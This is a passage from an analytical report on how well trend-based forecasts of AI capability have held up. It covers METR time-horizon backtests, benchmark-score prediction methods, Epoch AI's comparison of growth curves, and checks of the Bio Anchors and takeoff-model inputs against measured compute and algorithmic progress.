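A later cutoff changes the result considerably. Each row below shows the predicted time from a later system's release until the trend reaches 320 minutes, based on the trend from GPT-4 to that system.

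| Cutoff at release of | Doubling time | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 174 days | 420 days | 273 days | 147 days too late |
| o3 | 149 days | 210 days | 222 days | 12 days too early |
| GPT-5 | 148 days | 86 days | 109 days | 23 days too early |

An analyst would conclude from the first row alone that exponential trends badly underestimate progress, and from the second alone that they are accurate to within two weeks. Each row relies on a line through only two noisy points. A line fitted to every record-setting system before the cutoff would depend less on any one system.

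The example also shows how long a test has to run. On METR's revised suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. To tell that pace from a 174-day doubling time with a single horizon measurement, an analyst has to wait until the two predicted horizons differ by more than the measurement error. If the error is a factor of two, or one doubling, that takes about 530 days.

Another problem probably makes this miss look smaller than it was. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, and much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in that range. The 174-day pace therefore includes some easy doublings. The trend underestimated the systems that followed, even though it should have overestimated them if later doublings were harder.

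### Early tests: predicting strong systems from weak ones

Researchers were backtesting benchmark scores before anyone measured time horizons, but most of them were testing whether the scores of small or weak systems could predict those of large or strong ones.

One source of data was BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) ranked the tasks by how predictable their scores were and found some very predictable and others very unpredictable. David Owen modelled BIG-bench scores as a function of training compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. This makes sense if scores on individual tasks rise suddenly but at different times, because the average over many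 tasks will still rise smoothly.

Owen's paper also identified a limit that applies to most later work. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, and Ho and colleagues cite Owen for the point that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part. While every system scores near zero, the data contain almost no information about when scores will start to rise or how fast.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids part of this problem. Training compute is a poor guide to ability across companies because some developers get far more ability from the same amount of compute. The paper instead uses scores on standard benchmarks, reducing the results for 77 open models from 21 families to three principal components. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together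 accounted for about 97%. An S-curve then related these components to a score on a harder task.

To test it, they split the models by training compute rather than by date. They fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, and predicted the other 30. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of curve to training compute and to the number of parameters. On four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size, predictions from the benchmark components had much smaller errors than predictions from compute.

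The researchers also had to make two of these tasks, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, harder to predict. The usual cutoff would have left many near-perfect models in the fitting data, making it trivial to predict that stronger models would also do well. The researchers therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed a school mathematics test from the components. Any backtest of a benchmark score needs a similar check, because a cutoff placed after the steep part of the curve makes almost every method look accurate.

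In tests of AI agents, which take many steps and use tools, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of performers instead of splitting systems by compute, because compute figures for the leading commercial systems weren't public. This left GPT-4 and Claude 2 to predict on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on another. The curve, fitted to systems that scored more than 10 points lower, predicted their scores accurately. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because each test had only one or two systems to predict.

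They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, which was far larger than any model in the fitting data. The predictions held up on the emergent tasks, which rules out their having tuned the curves to the original test models.

But none of these results predicts when a system will reach a given score. The method uses a system's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its score on a harder one, so the system has to exist already. A forecaster who wants to predict the harder score for 2028 must also predict the standard scores for that year.

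### Pimpale and colleagues' comparison of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper to add that missing step. They tested six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two predict the score directly from release date or training compute with an S-curve. The other four first use a straight line to predict either the first principal component or the Chatbot Arena Elo rating from date or compute, then use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from that.

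Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that should have produced the same training loss. They made this adjustment because developers often train a small model on more data than would be efficient, since a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

The backtest used 38 models that had both an Elo rating and scores on six public benchmarks, which covered instruction-following, mathematics, graduate-level science and general reasoning. The researchers ordered the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth.

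They first tested the S-curve alone, on all the models, to see how well each measure predicts a benchmark score when the analyst already knows the measure's value. To keep the test fair, they left the benchmark they were predicting out of the principal component. The average error was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1. Ruan and colleagues had also found that benchmark results predict better than compute. Release date did worst, as one would expect when the data include small, cheap models that came out late.

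The second test covered the whole path, from date or compute to benchmark score, and counted only record-setting models. The errors were:

| Starting from | Straight to benchmark | Through Elo | Through principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The best method, which forecast from date through the principal component, was off by about 8 percentage points. Forecasting from date alone, the simplest alternative in the table, was off by 12.5. The intermediate step therefore removed about a third of the error, a skill of 0.34. Adding a step doesn't reliably help, though, since forecasting from compute through Elo was less accurate than forecasting from compute directly.

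That failure did not show in the fit. All four straight lines predicting an ability measure from date or compute accounted for more than 91% of the variation among the record-setting models. They included the line from compute to Elo, which led to the worst forecasts of the six methods.

The ranking near the top is less certain. Few models in each group set records, and the researchers skipped groups with none, so one or two unusual models could easily reverse the order of 0.082 and 0.095. They warn that the errors are noisy for this reason.

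The short lead time is a more serious limit. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about accuracy over longer ones. An error of 8 points is a fair guide to the method's accuracy a few months ahead, but their published forecasts ran about two years ahead, to early 2027. Those forecasts were also for agent benchmarks, while the backtest used question-and-answer benchmarks.

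### How the January 2026 forecasts turned out

For those forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the method that had come second, which predicts an Elo rating from the date and then a benchmark score from the Elo rating. They chose it because almost every leading system had an Elo rating, whereas many lacked the benchmark scores needed to compute the principal component. They forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (which tests machine learning research engineering).

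| Benchmark | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best public setup | Central date for high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

A score of 1.0 on RE-Bench equals the expert baseline. The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best public setup.

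The two columns for January differ because of elicitation, which means giving a system better tools, prompts and chances to retry. The researchers ran 17 models with a simple set of tools: a file editor and two ways to run code. With these tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public setup using the same model solved 62.2%.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of benchmark results, lists SWE-bench scores that can be compared with the forecast. The highest before January 2026 is 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By that figure, the forecast of 87% was about 10 points too high.

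In the review, Kaliaperumal also estimates that the odds of solving a problem grew about 5.8-fold a year, so the miss can be expressed as a delay. At that rate, leading systems needed nearly five months to get from 76.8% to 87%, so they would have reached 87% in mid-April, about three months late. The next score in the list, 85.1% for GPT-5.5 in April, is consistent with that estimate.

The forecast date for 90% did slightly better relative to its stated uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% at the start of July, so scores passed 90% between one and four months after the central estimate of March. That is well inside the 95% interval, but the interval is almost two years wide and so not hard to hit. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, so only a very unusual outcome would count against that forecast.

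The main SWE-bench forecast was too optimistic, at least for January. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because their data came mostly from before reasoning models and progress might be faster with them.

This miss deserves limited weight because the scores are only roughly comparable. Kaliaperumal's list mixes companies' own results with independent ones. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%, but published scores under that model's name range from 33% to 62.2% depending on the setup, a spread almost three times the size of the miss. The forecast was for the best public setup, and a better setup for Opus 4.5 could have closed some of the gap.

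The benchmark's faulty tests and leaked problems make the later scores hard to interpret too. The scores of 93% to 97% in July 2026 are well above the 84% or so that the faulty tests should allow, so the forecast of 90% may have come close partly because of leaked problems.

Checking the 54% forecast requires scores from the researchers' own simple tools, which leaderboards don't include. Kaliaperumal's table of milestones has no Cybench or RE-Bench scores, so the 66% forecast for Cybench can't be checked in the same way. One benchmark with a faulty scale is a small sample for judging the method.

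### Two tests from before the 2025 systems

Tests of broader measures have mostly found the opposite error. In the September 2024 backtest by Ho and colleagues, the straight line came out slightly too low. Every system that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a line fitted to earlier systems could not have been used to predict them.

Whether "slightly" is the right word depends on where the line starts and on the unit. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, leading systems gained 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 afterwards. A September cutoff therefore includes a few months of the faster pace. A line fitted only to the data before April would have been about 0.34 units too low after one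 year.

Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting their scores into time horizons, a shortfall of 0.34 units becomes a factor of about 3.5. The same miss can look minor on a linear scale and severe in hours of work, which is another reason to state the unit before judging a forecast.

It is also easy to detect an acceleration that didn't happen. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long the observation period was. Their rule required the pace to double, and in the real data it fell just short, increasing by a factor of 1.95. The evidence for an acceleration in April 2024 is therefore suggestive, and METR's separate finding of faster growth that year strengthens it.

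Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report a larger miss in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper on whether companies will start to write their own software with AI agents instead of buying it. They fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading systems released in 2023 and 2024, then compared its predictions with the systems that followed the arrival of coding agents in February 2025. All eight later systems had longer horizons than predicted, and the median system's horizon was 3.6 times the predicted length.

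A factor of 3.6 is about 1.85 doublings. Malo and colleagues estimate that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, which makes the miss equal to about eight months of progress. The miss is larger than METR's usual measurement error, and the test covers systems released up to April 2026, more than a year after the cutoff. It is therefore better evidence of a real change of pace than the worked example above, which stopped at November 2025 and missed by a factor of 1.8.

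Eight misses out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem, because the misses aren't independent. All the predictions come from one line, so if that line was too shallow, every later system would land above it. The systems also share one set of tasks. Malo and colleagues warn that their choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result, and that the result doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating.

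No one could have made this forecast at the time, either. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, after the cutoff, and the backtest uses figures from the revised suite. Those figures show steeper growth than the original ones, so some of the factor of 3.6 may come from the revision.

The worked example, Ho and colleagues' line and Malo and colleagues' exponential all begin between September 2024 and February 2025, and all underestimate what followed. They use overlapping systems and cover much of the same period, so they may all be measuring the same change of pace. They show that a steady trend can be off by several months when the pace changes, but not how often such changes happen. In the worked example, a trend that included o3 was already accurate to within a few weeks.

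## Telling apart curves that fit the same past

When a backtest shows that a trend missed a change of pace, the analyst has to choose a new curve, and several usually fit the past data closely. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's revised time horizons. One was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, two could bend upwards and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. On average, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, ten months later than the curve that bent upwards most. The gap grew to more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. The curve that levelled off almost never reached either horizon.

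### Five curves and what they imply

In the first four formulas below, t is the date and y is ability on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line, such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. If y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, it rises by one each time the horizon doubles. The sigmoid formula gives the horizon h itself, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula.

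To make the curves comparable, all five in the table have the horizon growing at three doublings a year at the last data point. The quadratic's growth rate then rises steadily, to four doublings a year after one year and five after two. The hyperbola starts with the same acceleration, and the sigmoid starts halfway to its ceiling.

| Curve | Formula | Doublings in the next 6 months | Doublings in the next 3 years |
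|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | 1.5 | 9 |
| Line with one break | y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − s) | 1.5 | 9 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 1.6 | 13.5 |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (T − t) | 1.6 | 18 |
| Sigmoid | h = L × σ(k(t − m)) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A line with one break changes slope from b to b + c at date s and is straight afterwards, so its forecast depends only on the recent pace. It matches the straight line in the table only because both start at three doublings a year. In practice, if progress has sped up, a single line fitted to the whole record will be shallower, because it averages the slow years with the fast ones.

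The quadratic and the hyperbola are both superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The quadratic gives a finite horizon at every date, but the hyperbola goes to infinity at date T, which in this example is six years after the last data point. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task an expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If anyone builds such a system, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The record doesn't help to estimate when the horizon would become infinite, though. The blogger also fitted METR's data with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the fit didn't change their estimate of that date.

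The sigmoid has a ceiling, L, and a midpoint, m, also called the inflection point. Long before the midpoint, the curve looks like an exponential. At the midpoint, the horizon is half the ceiling, so one doubling remains.

After six months, the straight line, the quadratic and the hyperbola differ by at most 0.14 doublings, or about 10%, which is well below METR's measurement error of a factor of two. The straight line and the quadratic take 17 months from the last data point to differ by a full doubling, but after three years they differ by a factor of more than 20. New measurements can therefore rule out a nearby ceiling quite soon, but they take much longer to separate steady growth from accelerating growth.

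Flexible curves also have an advantage at fitting the past. A quadratic with c set to zero is a straight line, so the best quadratic always fits at least as well as the best line. The blogger allowed for this by predicting each result from all the others. But those others included both earlier and later systems, so this mostly tests whether a curve can fill a gap in the record, which is easier than extending it. Adding METR's older systems, back to 2019, didn't help tell the curves apart either.

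### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test that used each curve to predict later systems from earlier ones. The test used four measures. The first was the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's revised 50% horizon. Epoch built the other two using a formula like the ECI's. One combined results from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME contest, and the other used the machine-learning test WeirdML.

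Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including the first four in the table above. For the line with one break, the software kept a single line unless a break improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The other four were:

- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line whose slope grows slowly, with the logarithm of time: y = a + t(b + c ln t)
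- a power law: y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1
- an exponential: y = a + b × eᶜᵗ

When y is the logarithm of the horizon, the last of these means that the number of doublings per year grows exponentially. None of the eight curves has a ceiling. The two made of separate pieces could have shown a slowdown, but the study didn't test a plateau directly.

Epoch AI scored forecasts using a rolling-origin test with an expanding window, moving the cutoff forward one observation at a time and keeping all the older data. The first cutoff left at least four or five points to fit, and ranged from January 2024 for METR's horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root-mean-square error for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, with six months as the main measure.

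It repeated the exercise on four versions of the data. One contained only record-setting systems, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, so that a burst of releases wouldn't count for more than a quiet period. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

Epoch AI then checked whether the winner depended on a few data points. It dropped each observation in turn, or each continuous tenth of the data for the daily series, and ranked the curves again each time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a group of "best-performing" curves. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

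Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The pair of separate lines, one of them for reasoning models, predicted best across these three measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast.

This result favours a change to a faster but steady pace, because both lines are straight, but only weakly over continuing acceleration. Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate because several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure. This is what the table above suggests, since six months is too short for such curves to diverge.

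The pair of lines also relied on hindsight, so its success is no evidence that anyone could use it to predict the next such change.

Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label too. Within the same few months, developers also began to use more computation on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Any of these changes could have caused the faster pace.

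Its other main warning is that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Progress may not have sped up at all on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. A computer can check WeirdML answers too, so automatic checking can't be the only thing that matters. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual limits explain the result, because systems get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

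### A sigmoid that predicted a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to the data for 15 record-setting systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed when the paper came out. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

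These errors are in-sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and they are measured in minutes rather than doublings, so the latest systems dominate them. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of 5.4 minutes adds 29 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by six minutes adds 36. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore get the first few years badly wrong and still have a low total error, as long as it fits the latest systems.

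The inflection date also gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the sigmoid must have been near 100 minutes at its inflection in early June. Since that is half the ceiling, the curve should level off at around 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last system in the paper's data and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. METR published that figure seven weeks before the paper's date. Its confidence interval went down to 110 minutes, so it couldn't rule out the ceiling alone. But in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly 12 hours. The switch to the revised suite can't explain this, because it raised the horizons of recent systems by 55% at most. Even METR's estimate without public tasks, a little over seven hours, is more than twice the ceiling.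 When METR capped the length of every task at eight hours, to allow for overestimates of the longest ones, recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

So the simple sigmoid has failed in the way METR warned about when explaining why it doesn't use such curves. METR says that when the data cover only the early part of a sigmoid, small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. Here, after adding one more system, the ceiling would have had to rise by at least 40% for the curve to reach that system's score.

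The researchers also proposed a second model, which treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The idea is that larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning became the main driver as those gains ran out.

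The researchers prove that if the sigmoids have evenly spaced midpoints, their product grows exponentially until the first midpoint, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last. METR's horizons have instead doubled faster over time. Under this result, a fixed set of technologies can't produce that pattern, so a new one must have joined partway through, as the researchers believe reasoning did in 2024. Their forecast of a plateau therefore depends on there being no further breakthrough of similar size, and they leave the question of whether one will occur to others.

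This model is harder to test, because its predictions are nearly the same as those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending the 207-day trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a horizon of roughly six hours on that date. Opus 4.6's horizon was already about twice that in February, so both curves were probably too low before they diverged. METR's suite can't reliably show whether horizons levelled off after July, since most of the horizons it would need to measure would be above 16 hours. But in November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau in 2026.

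The researchers said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. The failure of their sigmoid doesn't refute their point about fragility, because a sigmoid with a later plateau would look like an exponential today, just as theirs would have in 2024.

### What became of the seven-month trend

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months and reported that growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the longer trend to within 11%. In a later version, which includes o3, the difference had grown to about 20%. The result for o3 was so far above the long-run trend that it would be very unlikely if the pace had stayed the same (p = 0.006), and they now write in the abstract that the trend may have accelerated since 2024.

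By January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which is close to one doubling every three and a half months. A seven-month doubling time would have produced a 2.4-fold rise.

The estimate now depends heavily on the starting year. METR published these doubling times in January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where it gave them:

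| Systems released since | Original suite | Revised suite | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

If horizons had followed one straight line since 2019, changing the starting year of the fit would change the estimated doubling time little beyond noise. Either a break in the line or a smooth acceleration would make the estimate keep falling as the starting year moves later.

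The seven-month doubling time still holds as a long-run average. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon rose from two seconds to 3.5 minutes, or 6.7 doublings in about four years. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it doubled 6.5 times in 2.7 years. A line through the whole period has a slope between the two rates, and it was much too slow as a forecast for 2025.

The 89-day figure is uncertain because it covers less than two years and few systems, and estimates for such short periods vary a lot. For systems released in 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months in their early work, which left out the shortest tasks, and 143 days on the full suite. Errors in estimated task lengths can also distort the rate. When Kwa and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified instead, the doubling time was about 70 days. They think this is partly because the benchmark's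 annotators underestimated how long its easiest tasks take, which makes weak systems look weaker and steepens the trend. Four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average.

The ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian estimated also show the faster rise since 2024, so the flat stretch in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes does not seem to explain it. The horizon also rose quickly above that stretch, doubling about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, although an estimate from two points is rough.

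### A one-off jump or lasting acceleration

The main explanation for the faster pace is reinforcement learning, which developers have used to train systems to take many steps towards a goal. Kwa and colleagues suggested that it might be a better way of raising horizons, so that growth stays fast, or that developers might have made the easy gains in 2024 and 2025, after which growth will slow. They thought reinforcement learning was more likely than not to raise the growth rate.

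The argument for a one-off jump is mostly about computing power. While reinforcement learning used a small share of training computation, developers could increase it tenfold without greatly raising the total cost. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Kwa and colleagues note that the training computation of leading models had already grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they doubt that better algorithms can fully offset limits on further growth.

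The sixfold rise in the nine months after METR's paper is 1.3 doublings more than the seven-month trend implied, and those extra doublings would have taken about nine months at the old pace. Even if the rise was a one-off jump and growth then returned to one doubling every seven months, every later milestone would arrive about nine months earlier than the 2025 trend predicted. If the acceleration lasted, the difference would keep growing.

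The best evidence for lasting acceleration is Epoch AI's finding that the trend line for reasoning models rises two to three times as fast as the older one. A one-time jump would have left the two lines parallel. The faster pace has also lasted, with leading ECI scores rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's November 2026 estimate, which accounts for unreleased systems, suggests a further speed-up.

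The automation of AI research may also be starting to contribute to growth. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of this research once horizons reached tens of hours. If they are right, faster growth could continue even after the gains from reinforcement learning run out.

The faster pace may still be temporary. A temporary expansion of reinforcement learning would also produce a steeper line while it lasted. But the record no longer fits a single jump in late 2024 followed by a return to the old pace. The remaining disagreement is about how many years the faster pace can continue. Lines fitted to release dates, including Epoch AI's, can't show that, so an analyst has to look at what drives the growth, such as how much further developers can expand training.

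### Averaging the curves or reporting each one

An analyst who can't choose between curves can combine them, usually by taking a weighted average of their probabilities for each possible date. Past prediction errors can help set the weights if they differ clearly between curves. Otherwise, the weights are the analyst's own judgement, and readers need to see them. The blogger's example gives equal weight to the quadratic and the power law, for someone who believes in superexponential growth but has no preference between the two.

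Averaging the dates from different curves can mislead. The blogger's straight line reached a 125-year horizon in July 2032 on average, with a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033. The quadratic reached it in December 2029 on average, with an interval from July 2028 to March 2032. The midpoint of the two averages is March or April 2031, which is before the straight line's interval begins and late in the quadratic's. If a curve with a ceiling is added and never reaches that horizon, the average date doesn't exist. A median still works as long as the curves together give at least a 50% chance of eventually reaching it.

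Reporting each curve separately avoids both problems and shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of curve. Epoch AI's group of best-performing curves is a partial example. Separate reporting suits planners who have to be ready for early dates, because a combined median can hide the fastest plausible curve. But it leaves readers to decide how likely each curve is, so a full forecast would include both the separate results and the weighted combination.

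It also helps to say when new data should separate the curves. In the example at the start of this section, the straight line and the quadratic were one doubling apart after 17 months. From Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, even the straight line would reach about 227 hours by then. Testing that would require tasks that take a skilled person more than a month, but the longest task in the suite METR used for Opus 4.6 takes 30 hours.

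## Testing a model's inputs one by one: compute and algorithmic progress since 2020

Analysts can test a causal model of AI progress one input at a time, which they can't do with a curve fitted to release dates. The event the model forecasts may be decades away, but they can compare inputs such as developers' spending on training with new data every year. Two of these models, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 and Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023, are old enough to check.

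Cotra asked when a developer could first afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In its simplest form, her calculation is a division:

years to wait = log₁₀(computation required ÷ computation used now) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still to cross, and the denominator is the number developers cross each year.

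Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would require, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with the human brain in several ways. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

| Anchor | Training transformative AI takes as much computation as... | Central estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
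| Neural network (three versions) | a network with the brain's processing power would need, judging by current networks | 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP | 65% |
| Genome | a network with that power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, would need | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low. She estimated the growth rate by combining forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. The model gave a median date of 2052, which she stated as 2050, and about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

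Davidson introduced his model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report published by Open Philanthropy. The model also measures progress in effective compute, but it includes the period when AI can do some but not all work. In the abstract, he estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The feedback loop from automated research shortens the time between these two levels.

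### Forecast and measured growth

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compares the growth rates in both models with later estimates. Alexander drew on John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 with data from Epoch AI. The table shows Cotra's doubling times as growth rates, and the measured rates come from Crox and Alexander.

| Yearly growth in | Cotra, from 2025 | Measured |
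|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4x | 2.5x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2x to 1.4x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.3x to 2.6x | 10.7x to 12x |

Alexander judges that both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve about 1.3x a year. Epoch AI estimates about 3x, so developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same performance.

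He estimates total growth at 10.7x a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6x. He puts the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance would take about 22 years at 3.6x a year and about 12 years at 10.7x, so the projected date for human-level AI, counting from 2020, moves from 2042 to 2032.

The 3.6x figure is probably a mistake, though. Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth in physical computation, which excludes gains from algorithms. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.5x, and Crox also gives 2.5x for Davidson's original settings. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, so the forecasts were for later dates than Alexander's figures imply.

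Correcting algorithmic progress alone cuts the 30 years to about 16, correcting only the growth of physical computation cuts them to about 18, and correcting both cuts them to 12. The separate reductions add up to more than the combined one because each correction removes fewer years once the other has shortened the time. On these growth rates, algorithmic progress is still the largest single error, but the growth of physical computation is also a large one.

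### How two errors cancelled

That comparison is unfair to Cotra in one respect. She forecast slow growth in spending only from 2025, because she expected developers to scale up quickly before then. For the years up to 2025, the fair test is to compare actual spending with the level she predicted.

In 2020 she assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the computation used in the largest runs then grew by a factor of four to five each year, the largest in 2025 took 5 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and her forecast of physical computation was right to within about a factor of two.

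Yet both numbers she multiplied seem to have been wrong. Hadshar compared them with Epoch AI's estimates as of 2023 in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The most expensive training run up to then had cost less than $100 million. At 2.5x a year, spending takes two and a half years to grow tenfold, so the most expensive run probably still cost less than $1 billion in 2025.

Cotra's forecast of computation per dollar, by contrast, was too low. By 2022 she had raised her figure for 2025 more than ninefold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, because newer chips were more powerful, large companies paid less for them than she had assumed, and developers were getting more computation out of each chip. The raised figure was already too low by 2023.

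The two errors offset each other, so the total was right even though both inputs were wrong. An analyst who checked only the total would have missed both. The errors may not keep offsetting each other. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy but let computation per dollar keep improving by up to six orders of magnitude, so errors that canceled out in 2025 could add up later.

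Predicted dates can hide errors in the same way. Growing by six orders of magnitude at 3.3x a year takes nearly as long as growing by twelve at 10.7x, so two models with these different inputs would predict nearly the same date. If transformative AI arrived then, that alone wouldn't show which model was right.

Cotra's forecast of physical computation was close, so nearly all of her error up to 2025 came from algorithms. At the 1.3x annual improvement she assumed, training becomes 3.7 times as efficient in five years, compared with 243 times at 3x a year. This difference alone made her forecast of effective compute about 65 times too low.

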